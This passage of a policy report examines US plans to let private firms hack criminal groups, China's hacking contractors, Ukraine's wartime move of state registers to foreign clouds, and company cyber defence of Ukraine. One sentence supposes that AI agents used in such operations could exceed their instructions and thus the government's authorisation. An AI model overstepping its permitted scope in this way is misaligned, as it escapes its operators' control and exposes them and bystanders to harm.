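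The Trump administration moved more gradually. On 6 March 2026 it published a national cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*). *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) says the intended targets included foreign militaries and intelligence services as well as criminals. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said soon afterwards that he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns. Five months later Trump authorised companies to run something close to such campaigns, but only against criminals and under government control.

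### What the August 2026 memorandum allows

Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) on 12 August. It puts the programme in the National Coordination Center, a law enforcement body at the Department of Homeland Security. Two directors run it, one from that department and one from the Justice Department.

American companies in the programme may conduct two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", they secretly enter a system without its owner's permission to collect information, such as a ransomware gang's files. In a "cyber effects operation", they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or the data in them, for example by wiping the gang's servers.

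A company first has to pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments. It can then make commercial agreements with other businesses to get information about the criminals attacking them. Federal, state, local and tribal agencies can also suggest groups to target. The company uses this information to propose a specific operation. Officials check that the operation won't interfere with the work of the military, the intelligence agencies or other departments, and the directors have to approve it in writing before the company acts. If the company finds that it has exceeded the approved limits, for instance by entering a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this at once.

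The two departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum leaves open whether anyone more senior could approve such an operation, as Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*.

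The close supervision is meant to bring companies under an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the lawfully authorised activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The administration is relying on this exemption to cover companies that work for those agencies. Hardy (2026) argues in *Missed the Marque* that the exemption explains why law enforcement officials are in charge of the programme instead of the military, which has far more experience of such operations. No court has decided whether the exemption protects a private contractor.

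A company that follows these procedures acts as the government's agent, so nothing it does under the programme is quasi-sovereign.

### Russian criminals who also work for the state

The memorandum limits operations to foreign criminal groups. It excludes any group that is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated" under such a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection.

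The word "wholly" makes this exclusion narrower than some commentary suggests, including CSIS's description of the memorandum as forbidding operations against state-associated groups. A gang that steals mostly for itself but sometimes works for an intelligence service is associated with a state and still a permitted target. Many state-linked groups could fall into this category. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may even reflect an interest in pursuing criminals whom foreign governments use as proxies.

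Russia has many criminal hackers with ties to the state. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing and protecting the hackers who broke into Yahoo, one of whom also hacked for personal profit. The US Treasury says that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp crime group, worked for the FSB while his organisation stole money. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, which recounts both cases, quotes the former White House cyber coordinator Michael Daniel as saying that the exact relationship between such hackers and the state is "often impossible" to determine.

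Gangs' relationships with the Russian state also change quickly. A local security office may protect a gang in return for bribes one day, and a team from Moscow may recruit the same gang for a state operation the next, according to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025). An official's correct decision to approve a target could therefore be out of date within a month. Even proof that a gang has contact with the FSB doesn't show that the FSB controls it.

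CSIS warns that sorting criminals from state hackers could take months, and the chance to act may have passed by then. The presumption avoids this delay by letting an operation go ahead while a group's status is still unclear. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer objects in CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?* that the less officials know, the more groups they can approve as targets, and that a gang under attack could simply claim to be the state.

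In practice, the intelligence agencies should catch some of the mistakes. In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, Uren (2026) argues that they have a strong interest in checking targets, because a contractor could stumble into the agencies' own operations. But an agency that recognises a target may not want to explain how it did so. Daniel sees a possible advantage in the ambiguity, because Moscow would have to either object to an attack on a gang, and so admit to a relationship with it, or keep quiet and let the gang suffer. He also warns that the consequences would be much greater if a company accidentally hit Russian intelligence officers.

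### The case for the programme and the case against

Supporters mostly point to the scale of the problem. Americans lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, by the administration's count. Uren observes that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the National Security Agency concentrates on foreign intelligence and the military's Cyber Command on war. That leaves hundreds of gangs with little to fear. Private companies have skilled people to spare and often hold the best data on the criminals. Joshua Steinman, a former Trump official, told CyberScoop that China and Russia already hack "at scale" and that criminals are "low-hanging fruit" for a larger American workforce.

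The capacity gap is real, but filling it may not require letting companies hack. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that the existing approach works. In international operations against the criminal groups Emotet, Hive and LockBit, governments were in charge and used warrants, allied police and private expertise. Supporters of letting companies hack can reply that such operations take a long time to arrange and reach few of the groups. But the Star Blizzard case suggests that a group that can recover within weeks from losing its domains may also recover from losing a server, whoever wipes it. More frequent attacks might wear gangs down, but nobody has yet shown this.

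Critics worry that a foreign government would retaliate if it found a private American company in its systems. Uren considers this fear overblown because North Korea and Russia faced no serious consequences for the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which caused enormous damage. This is reasonable evidence that Western governments are slow to escalate, but weaker evidence about how Russia would react as the injured party. It could arrest or threaten a company's staff without starting a war. Uren thinks good secrecy would protect them, but Chris Painter, a former US cyber diplomat, told Defense One that an adversary could expose a company's role whatever the company did to hide it.

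Errors could also hurt bystanders. Criminals run their operations from hijacked computers, so the server a company wants to wipe may belong to a clinic in Brazil. The rules on going beyond an approved operation give only American people and systems as examples. Michael Garcia, a former US cyber official, wanted courts to oversee the programme, as they do when a company seizes domains. The memorandum requires a judge's permission only where other law already does.

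The memorandum does not promise to protect companies from state prosecutors, foreign courts or private lawsuits. Cooper and Chertoff point to a recent Supreme Court decision, *Fluor v. Hencely*, under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not order or authorise. Companies that use AI agents are particularly exposed, because an agent that exceeds its instructions also exceeds the government's authorisation. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that companies could then lose their bonds or face lawsuits "at machine speed".

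All this makes it doubtful that the programme is worthwhile for a large technology company with customers and staff around the world. The memorandum doesn't explain how companies will earn money from it, and Microsoft can already take down criminals' domains under a court's protection. According to Karpf's *Section 1604*, Microsoft obtained an order in June 2026 against more than 200 addresses used by two families of password-stealing malware. Cooper and Chertoff expect the participants to be mainly defence contractors and small specialist hacking firms. If so, the programme will expand an existing contracting business more than it changes the role of companies like Microsoft and Google. This disappoints some enthusiasts. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* calls for private "corsairs" who would retaliate against a wider range of adversaries.

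### Where the programme stands

The directors had until 11 October 2026 to write the operating procedures. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still filling the leadership posts and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them. It is therefore too early to judge the programme by its results.

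Even when there are results, the public may not learn much about them. The memorandum requires a first report by 8 February 2027 and then one a year, addressed to two White House officials. One is the national cyber director, whose office changed hands in November. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the office temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation. Uren, who supports the programme, wants much more oversight than this. A draft from a congressional defence committee, which would let the Pentagon hire companies for cyber operations, gives an example of stricter reporting. According to Karpf, the Pentagon would have to report each operation to Congress within 48 hours of its start, naming the contractor and the federal employee who watched it.

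### China's hacking contractors

The Chinese government buys hacking services from private companies. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of internal documents from i-Soon, a contractor based in Shanghai, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included contracts, product manuals and years of staff chat messages. i-Soon's customers were mostly police and state security offices, and its victims included foreign governments, telecommunications companies and Chinese dissidents abroad. In the messages, employees complained about low pay and discussed how to win more business.

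In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers in an indictment that added detail about how the market worked. They alleged that the company charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes an agency ordered the work, and at other times i-Soon hacked a target on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen. At least 43 police and state security bureaus were customers or prospects.

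i-Soon could break in first and look for a buyer later, which is the largest difference from the American programme. An American company can propose a target, and may have a financial reason to propose many, but it cannot lawfully begin without written approval. i-Soon's customers got a wide choice of stolen data at low prices and didn't have to plan or supervise every operation. But the Chinese state had less control over whom its contractors attacked, and a company that hacks a foreign ministry on speculation can create a diplomatic problem that no official chose.

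CSIS wants the United States to learn from China's use of small suppliers, because the American system tends to exclude such firms. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring rules that let smaller companies take part. But small firms that compete on price may find it harder to keep their staff happy and protect their secrets. The i-Soon leak gave foreign investigators information about Chinese state hacking that would otherwise have taken them years to gather.

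## How Ukraine's government data was moved to foreign clouds

In 2022 Ukraine and several American companies protected the Ukrainian government's data by copying much of it to data centres abroad. The most important data were the state registers, the official databases of who owns a house, who runs a company or who is married to whom. A government can replace a bombed land office fairly quickly, but if it loses the land register, people may be unable to prove that they own their homes.

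Before the invasion, Ukrainian law required certain government data and some private data to stay on servers inside the country, according to Amazon. Such a rule keeps records under the control of the country's own courts and officials, but it also leaves the servers exposed to attack by an invading army.

### Which law allowed the move

According to Amazon, Ukraine's parliament solved this problem a week before the invasion by passing a law that let data move to the cloud. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, also credits the law, which he wrote "allowed for the transfer of registries abroad" (quoted in dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*, 2025). FutureScot's *Cloud tactics keep Ukraine online*, an article produced in partnership with Amazon, calls it emergency legislation.

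The text of the law contradicts all this. The Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, passed *On Cloud Services* on 17 February 2022, but Article 11 forbids public bodies to process state registers in data centres abroad. The law took effect only on 16 September, six months after its publication. It was not emergency legislation either, because the bill had been before parliament since December 2019, according to the European Business Association's *EBA welcomes the adoption of the Law on Cloud Services* (2022).

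On 12 March the cabinet adopted Resolution No. 263, which let state and local authorities put their systems in clouds outside Ukraine, as Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* explains. Three days later parliament passed a law allowing registers and their backups to be kept abroad during martial law and for six months afterwards. But the Verkhovna Rada lists the law's first official publication as 30 June, and the law took effect the next day. Until then, the cabinet resolution was the clearest authority for the move.

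Amazon's equipment had reached Ukraine about two weeks before even that resolution. It is unclear what legal authority officials relied on in the meantime. Copying data onto a device inside the country may not have broken any rule, and Ukraine had declared martial law on 24 February. Officials probably acted first and left the legal question for later. Ukraine had to improvise, although the company version suggests that it had its legislation ready when the war began. Other governments therefore have a practical reason to get this history right.

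In December 2022, the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine set detailed rules in Resolution No. 1500. An agency that wants to use a foreign cloud needs approval from the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which has ten working days to reply. The provider must be certified to meet international security standards. Confidential data in backups must be encrypted, and only the Ukrainian side may have the keys. The rules prohibit sending state secrets and restricted official information abroad.

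### From a London embassy to Kyiv

On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of Amazon had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador, Vadym Prystaiko, at the embassy in London. Maxwell runs the part of Amazon's cloud division that advises governments on technology. They listed the most important data with pen and paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*. Their list included the population register, property and tax records, bank records, education records and anti-corruption databases.

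Amazon then sent three Snowballs, rugged computers about the size of a suitcase that can each store up to 80 terabytes, from Dublin to Kraków in Poland. They arrived on Saturday morning, two days after the lunch. Ukrainians took them across the border, and they reached their destinations late that night and early on Sunday. One destination was evidently Kyiv, where The Stack reports that officials received the devices during the fighting. Technicians plugged them into government servers and copied the data.

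The Los Angeles Times reports that much of the data then went to Amazon over secure networks, and that the devices went back to the company carrying encrypted data. Maxwell told the newspaper about tense moments at the baggage carousel. But when The Stack asked whether the devices had physically left the country again, he declined to answer for security reasons.

Amazon said in 2022 that the operation had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data from 27 ministries, 18 universities, a large online school and dozens of private companies. It also reported 61 government migrations, as quoted in Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*. In April 2023 Amazon's updated page listed 42 government authorities, 24 universities and 100 government migrations. The page still gave the total as "over 10 petabytes", so either the later migrations were small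 or Amazon had not recalculated the total.

These are the company's own numbers, and the 10 petabytes are easy to mistake for government data. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved 4 petabytes to Amazon in less than 45 days. If the total includes the bank's data, as the Los Angeles Times implies, that data makes up nearly two-fifths of it.

In June 2022 a Ukrainian deputy minister said that Ukraine had moved, or was in talks to move, about 150 registers or their backups abroad, according to GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*. In February 2025 Fedorov said that more than 100 registers and other systems were in the cloud. The number could still have grown, because the 2022 figure included moves that were only under discussion.

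The amount of government data that Microsoft and Google held is less clear. Microsoft helped with the migration, but its estimate of the value of its support for Ukraine does not separate hosting from other aid. President Zelensky gave Microsoft, Google and Amazon a peace prize for their help, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). Microsoft has since signed a memorandum with the digital ministry covering cloud systems and hybrid systems, which combine a provider's data centres with the customer's own, according to Ukrinform's *From AI to cloud technologies*.

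Ukraine itself decided to send official records abroad, a decision that states normally reserve for themselves. Amazon quickly and generously offered the equipment and storage that the government had asked for. Its role was not quasi-sovereign, although Fedorov said that its leaders had made "a decision that saved the Ukrainian government and economy".

### Why anyone would carry data in a suitcase

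The data went by road, even though both ends had an internet connection, because there was so much of it. One device holds 80 terabytes, or 640 trillion bits. A line of 1 gigabit per second carries a billion bits each second, so it would need 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days, to send that much. The same calculation gives the other times below.

| Amount of data | Devices needed | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
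|---|---|---|---|
| 80 terabytes (one device) | 1 | 7.4 days | 18 hours |
| 240 terabytes (the first three devices) | 3 | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| 4 petabytes (PrivatBank) | 50 | 370 days | 37 days |
| 10 petabytes (Amazon's total) | 125 | 926 days | 93 days |

These are best cases, because they assume that the line carries no other traffic and never fails, and a ministry in a city under attack can't count on either. A device also has to be filled and emptied, but it is filled over the building's internal network, which keeps working if a missile cuts the cable outside.

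The table also shows that the first three devices could hold only 240 terabytes, or 2.4% of the 10 petabytes. The rest must have travelled over networks, on other devices or on repeated trips by the same ones. PrivatBank could have moved its 4 petabytes over a fast network connection, since sending that much data in 45 days takes an average of about 8 gigabits per second.

Still, three devices may have been enough for the records that mattered most. Registers are mostly text, which takes up little space. A register with 40 million entries of 100 kilobytes each would occupy 4 terabytes, and one device could hold 20 registers of that size. The real registers may be larger, especially if they include scanned documents, but the first shipment was probably much more valuable than its share of the total data suggests.

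### What a foreign copy protects against

Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times that "you can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile". A missile can destroy a data centre, but the provider keeps copies of the data in several places outside the country under attack. To destroy every copy, Russia would have to strike buildings in states with which it is not at war.

A copy abroad also limits what an occupier can do with a captured government office. Officials installed by Russia could rewrite the local land register and hand out the homes of people who had fled. Ukraine would still have the earlier version, which owners could use to claim their property after the war. The copy does not stop the occupier from reading data on captured servers, which might include the addresses of soldiers' families.

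The third danger is destructive malware, which erases data or makes it unusable. If the malware spreads through a ministry's network, a copy kept elsewhere should survive, but only if it is really separate. A copy that updates automatically may reproduce the deletions.

The same problem arises when an intruder steals an administrator's password, because the password opens the foreign copy as easily as the local one. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Concept for the Development of Cloud Services in Ukraine*, a draft plan for 2026 to 2031, makes the provider responsible for its buildings, machines and networks, and the agency responsible for its own settings, user accounts and data. A careless ministry can therefore lose all its data even if Amazon makes no mistakes. Other company teams in Ukraine did the separate job of looking for intruders already inside a network.

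Moving data abroad also makes a ministry more dependent on its internet connections. A clerk without power or internet access can't use a register stored in another country, however safe it is. In November 2022, Fedorov described the blackouts caused by Russian strikes on the power grid as Ukraine's biggest challenge at the time.

Some systems never moved abroad. Ukraine has allowed defence systems to use clouds in NATO countries, but a defence official quoted in The Odessa Journal said that the register of conscripts would stay on Ukrainian territory. An online service that draws on several databases stops working when any one of them fails, so a failure in one system in Ukraine can stop services that otherwise run abroad.

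Finally, the government depends on its provider. According to the draft plan, relying on a single company makes it expensive to leave. If the government holds the encryption keys, the provider cannot read a stored backup, but it can still raise its prices or close the account. Cutting off a government in wartime would be much closer to a quasi-sovereign decision than Amazon's offer of help was.

### The attack on the registers in December 2024

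On 19 December 2024 hackers attacked the registers of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which manages around 60 state databases. Ukrainian authorities suspected Russian military intelligence. The ministry shut down all its registers to prevent further damage, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Justice reassured* (2024).

Without the registers, most property sales and long leases stopped, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) explains. Notaries went back to paper for some of their work. Several services in Diia, the government's smartphone app, failed because the app could not connect to their databases, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Ukraine war* (2025).

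The hackers claimed to have destroyed all the data they could reach, including backups on servers in Poland. The ministry replied that it had backups and that "no information has been lost", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's biggest cyber attack on Ukraine* (2024). On 22 December a deputy minister expected full restoration within two weeks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks, Justice Ministry says*, but it took four weeks.

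The ministry restored the registers in stages:

- By 30 December notaries could again register wills, inheritance cases and powers of attorney, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024).
- On 4 January the civil register, which records births, marriages and deaths, came back, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* (2025).
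- On 10 January the company register followed, as reported by Volokita (2025), in *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register*.
- On 20 January the ministry announced that all registers were working, though staff still had to enter records from the weeks of the outage, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*.

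The ministry's claim that the data survived is credible, because it could hardly have rebuilt the registers in a month without at least one good copy. The ministry's statements don't establish where that copy was, and the Estonian authority noted in February 2025 that details of the attack remained scarce, so the recovery can't be credited to foreign clouds. If the hackers did erase backups in Poland, the attack also shows that intruders can reach a foreign copy without a missile strike.

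Property records had been on Maxwell and Prystaiko's list on the first day of the war, yet nearly three years later the property register was unavailable for a month. Ukraine evidently had no duplicate of the whole system that it could safely switch on. To run a register, a ministry needs more than backed-up data. It also needs the software, working logins and connections to every other system that uses the register. After a break-in, it has to check that none of these still lets the intruders in. Keeping a second system ready costs far more than keeping a copy of the data.

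The government seems to have blamed the attack partly on poor management. It removed the head of the state enterprise that ran the registers and ordered the enterprise's first audit, according to Ukrainian News' *Justice Ministry completes work on restoring registers*. The enterprise had long been an obvious target, so the lack of an earlier audit suggests that its ordinary security had received less attention than the danger from missiles.

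### Who pays now

At first the companies covered the costs themselves. The Los Angeles Times reported that Amazon had spent about $75 million on its Ukraine effort by late 2022, including the data transfers. Amazon also trained Ukrainians, including refugees in Poland, to use its systems. Maxwell acknowledged that the training benefited Amazon by increasing the number of people with skills the company needs.

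Ukraine has since been turning this aid into ordinary purchasing. In February 2025 the cabinet adopted Resolution No. 154, which set up a standard contract, a catalogue of providers and security requirements for providers. Providers must register before selling to the state, which takes six to twelve months according to an estimate published by the legal directory Chambers and Partners (2025). The cabinet later let agencies buy from unregistered companies until 31 December 2026, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*. Many state systems still rely on global providers.

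Under the draft plan, the money comes from state and local budgets, foreign technical assistance and international organisations. The plan does not give each source's share, but it forecasts that public spending on cloud services will grow by 12 to 15% a year from 2026 to 2028. In a ministry survey of public bodies in December 2025, 35% named lack of money as an obstacle to using the cloud and 31% named lack of staff. The Ministry of Digital Transformation nevertheless wrote in its note on the draft that the plan needs no additional budget funds. This is hard to believe unless donors and private investors pay for most of the underground data centres in the plan.

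### Data embassies

Estonia had worked on the same problem before the war. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important registers in a data centre there, under Estonian control and with legal protection similar to an embassy's. This arrangement is called a *data embassy*, and Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg. A data embassy differs from Ukraine's emergency migration mainly in its legal basis, an agreement between two states in which the host promises not to search or seize what is inside. An ordinary cloud customer has a contract with a company, which has to obey the courts of the countries where it operates.

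Ukraine took a small step in this direction in March 2022, when parliament's second law allowed encrypted backups on physical storage devices in Ukrainian diplomatic missions. The draft plan proposes a network of data embassies, either inside Ukrainian missions or in separate data centres protected by treaty. It describes a mission's premises as sovereign Ukrainian territory, which is a common mistake. The host state's officials may not enter an embassy without permission, but the premises remain the host's territory. A data embassy's security therefore depends on the host keeping its word, which an EU or NATO member would have strong reasons to do.

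It is less certain how far other states have followed Ukraine's example. Maxwell said in 2022 that several governments had asked Amazon about keeping backups abroad, with particular interest from East Asia, but he named none of them. Estonia's agreement also predates Ukraine's migration, so a new data embassy may follow Estonia's example more than Ukraine's.

Ukraine has become more cautious about foreign clouds. At a meeting in April 2025, its national cybersecurity centre discussed how to keep data under Ukrainian jurisdiction and rely less on foreign technology, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2025). A draft plan would put the most sensitive data in fortified data centres inside Ukraine and keep backups of it in data embassies. Public clouds run by companies would have a supporting role.

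It is unclear whether Ukraine can legally keep its government data abroad after the war. Fedorov's ministry said that the February 2025 resolution lets agencies leave data abroad permanently. But the law of March 2022, as it stood in November 2023, requires authorities to bring registers and backups back to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law, and a cabinet resolution cannot normally override a statute. In June 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to amend the cloud law. According to Sud.ua's *Cloud services and data centers await new operating rules*, the bill mostly concerns contracts, providers' paperwork and the regulator's powers. Unless parliament also changes the rule on location, Ukraine could have to move its registers back within range of Russian missiles after martial law ends.

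## What companies did to defend Ukraine's networks, and how much it mattered

Copying data abroad protected Ukraine against losing it. Other company teams tried to stop Russian hackers from doing damage. They watched computers inside Ukraine for signs of intrusion, wrote code to block new malware and kept government websites online.

Many Western observers had expected all-out cyber attacks on Ukraine, according to the Atlantic Council, and American officials feared that malware would spread worldwide, as NotPetya had in 2017. The attacks were numerous but did much less harm than expected. Experts still disagree about how much credit the companies deserve.

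### The warning on the night of the invasion

In January 2022 Microsoft found a *wiper*, malware that erases data, in more than a dozen Ukrainian networks. It alerted the Ukrainian government and then set up a secure line to its cyber officials, according to Microsoft's *The hybrid war in Ukraine*. An American military team had been in Kyiv since early December. The United States gave Ukraine a list of targets that Russian hackers had already broken into, according to the London think tank Chatham House.

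Several hours before the invasion began on 24 February, Microsoft detected another wiper, which it named FoxBlade. Russian military intelligence had launched it against 19 government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* describes how the company told Kyiv at once. Within three hours it had written *signatures* for FoxBlade, which let security software recognise the malware.

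Microsoft also contacted Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House. She helped the company warn other countries in case FoxBlade spread to NATO's armed forces or European banks, according to *Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict* (Pell, 2022). That night the White House introduced Microsoft's team to cyber officials in Poland and the Baltic states, according to Li (2022), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce. A participant in Grossman and colleagues' workshop described what was probably the same warning and said it reached all 30 NATO allies.

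### How the defence worked

Microsoft and the Slovak security company ESET were especially useful because so many Ukrainian computers ran their software. When the software detected a suspicious file, it sent a record to the company. Analysts could then write a signature for the file and send it to every customer, sometimes within hours. In March 2022 hackers targeted a shipping company in Lviv with a wiper, and Microsoft's machine-learning models blocked it without human help, according to the company's report *Defending Ukraine* (2022).

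Microsoft also changed settings on Ukrainian computers from abroad. Its security software has a feature that stops unfamiliar programs from altering protected files. An organisation's own technicians normally switch it on, but reaching every machine during an invasion was difficult and could be dangerous. The Ukrainian government used special legal measures to let Microsoft switch it on remotely, in government offices and across the country. This is an unusual power for a foreign company to hold over a state's computers, but Microsoft's use of it was not quasi-sovereign because Ukraine granted it.

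Companies passed findings from their telemetry to Kyiv, American agencies shared intelligence with their Ukrainian partners, and CERT-UA published so many reports that it became an important source for everyone else. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, told The Washington Times (2023) that his agency had worked with technology companies to find and remove harmful operations in Ukraine. Companies were sometimes better connected than the agencies themselves. Pell cites a pre-invasion complaint by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that federal employees had asked the company for information held by other agencies because it was easier to get from Microsoft.

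Russian hackers often flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't reach it, which is called a *denial-of-service attack*. A protection service receives the traffic first, discards the flood and forwards the rest. Google provided this service for Ukrainian government websites and for embassies around the world. Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects web traffic, gave Ukrainian users free or additional security services. It also moved encryption keys off its servers in Ukraine and set the servers to become unusable if disconnected, so a Russian soldier who captured one would gain little.

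Smaller companies often had no contacts in Kyiv, so Greg Rattray and Matthew Murray founded the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC) to connect them with Ukrainian organisations. It collects requests from government bodies and state-owned companies and looks for American firms that can meet them. *A Parallel Terrain*, an early 2023 study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, explains that this helps because Ukrainian officials otherwise had to request and renew each company's help separately, in the middle of a war.

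### Industroyer2 and the power grid

On 8 April 2022, hackers from Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, also known as Sandworm, tried to cut off electricity in a region of Ukraine. They had cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. They had been inside the electricity company's network since February or earlier, and their malware, Industroyer2, was an improved version of the malware they used in 2016. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official, said the hackers had meant to leave 1.5 to 2 million people without power.

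CERT-UA and ESET found the malware and stopped the attack while it was under way. ESET had published an analysis of the earlier version in 2017, which probably helped. According to an early Ukrainian document, the hackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but Zhora later called this a mistake and said nobody had lost power. This is the best example of a company helping to prevent serious harm, though outsiders have to rely on Ukraine's account of the outcome.

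The same unit succeeded six months later. On 10 October 2022 it opened circuit breakers at a substation and caused a power cut, according to a November 2023 report by Mandiant, which investigated the breach for the victim. The hackers used a function of the station's own control software rather than special malware, and two days later they ran a wiper on the company's office network. Mandiant's work helped other grid operators look for the same method but came too late to stop the attack. The power cut coincided with mass Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, and the public did not learn for a year that hackers had caused it.

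### What the companies counted

Microsoft published the fullest early figures, in April and June 2022. In *Microsoft Issues Report of Russian Cyberattacks against Ukraine*, Schneier (2022) quotes the dates covered by Microsoft's count of destructive attacks. Google published its figures in February 2023, and Mandiant kept its own count of destructive attacks.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
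|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, April 2022 | Operations against Ukraine by at least six groups | From just before the invasion to April 2022 | More than 237 |
| Microsoft, April 2022 | Destructive attacks in Ukraine | 23 February to 8 April 2022 | Nearly 40 |
| Microsoft, June 2022 | Ukrainian organisations targeted with destructive malware | First four months of the war | 48 |
| Microsoft, June 2022 | Organisations outside Ukraine that Russian hackers tried to enter | First four months of the war | 128 in 42 countries, with a 29% success rate |
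| Mandiant | Destructive attacks in Ukraine | First week of the war | 5 |
| Mandiant | Destructive attacks in Ukraine | June to September 2022 | 1 |
| Google | Phishing campaigns against users in Ukraine | 2022 compared with 2020 | Up 250% |
| Google | Phishing campaigns against users in NATO countries | 2022 compared with 2020 | Up 300% |

The 29% covers only targets outside Ukraine, so it does not measure Ukraine's own defences. Microsoft wrote that those defences had held far more often than they had failed, but it gave no comparable rate. Google's percentages measure how often hackers tried, so they show that Ukraine needed defending but not how well the defences worked.

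In April, Microsoft wrote that it was "not able to evaluate" the broader strategic impact of Russia's operations, but in a June report it concluded that cyber defences had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities". Pell reports that a dozen experts interviewed by CyberScoop criticised the June report for lacking technical evidence. One of their examples was its claim that Russia had combined cyber and conventional weapons against a nuclear power plant. On 2 March, Microsoft had seen hackers inside the network of the company that owned the plant, and Russian troops attacked the plant the next day. That doesn't show that the hackers helped the troops or coordinated with them.

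The basic counts of attacks are more trustworthy than the companies' conclusions about how much their help mattered. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Bateman (2022) notes that technology companies have a commercial reason to present their help as highly successful. But he finds that Microsoft, Mandiant and the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit in Geneva, all recorded a burst of destructive attacks around the invasion and then a steep fall.

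### Why the attacks did not achieve more

By Microsoft's count, Russian hackers attacked 22 organisations with destructive malware in the first week of the war. The average fell to about three attacks a week over the next five weeks, and to one a week from mid-April. Software that blocks malware reduces the share of attacks that succeed, but it doesn't directly reduce the number that hackers launch. New types of malware also became rarer. Both trends suggest that Russia was running out of prepared attacks. Defenders could have contributed by removing hackers from networks before they were ready to strike, so it isn't clear from these figures how much credit defenders deserve for the decline.

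Bateman rates the importance of 25 explanations for Russia's poor results. He gives high ratings to the small size of Russia's cyber forces and the time they needed to replace malware and access they had used up. Russia also divided its attention. Microsoft found that only 64% of Russian activity against known targets between February and June 2022 was aimed at organisations in Ukraine.

The damage was probably limited partly by Russia's own choice. By early 2023 security researchers had counted at least 16 wipers used in Ukraine, and only one of them, FoxBlade, sometimes spread by itself. Participants in Grossman and colleagues' workshop suggested that Russian military intelligence may have wanted attacks it could control, or feared escalation with NATO.

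It is less clear whether Russia spared Ukrainian networks because it wanted to use them. Chatham House reports that Russian forces at first left mobile phone infrastructure largely intact, and that Russia may still be collecting intelligence through it. Bateman gives this explanation little weight because Russia attacked telecommunications companies with both malware and missiles throughout the war. The two accounts could both be right if Russian commanders had different aims in different places, which would fit how they ran the rest of the invasion.

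#### Ukraine's own preparation

Ukraine had been preparing since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It published a national cybersecurity strategy in 2016, and foreign governments and companies paid for training and equipment. One of its largest telecommunications companies increased its security staff by about two-thirds between 2015 and 2022. Bateman points out that Ukraine suffered three exceptionally damaging attacks between 2015 and 2017 and none on that scale from 2018 until the invasion. This suggests that preparation helped, although Russia may have tried less hard in those years.

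Ukraine also benefited from having an internet that runs through many competing companies with equipment in different places, so no single failure can disconnect the country. Nobody had designed this structure for war, but Bateman rates it as highly important too. Before the invasion, the mobile operator Lifecell moved critical equipment from eastern Ukraine to the west. In March 2022, the three main operators let each other's customers use their networks free of charge.

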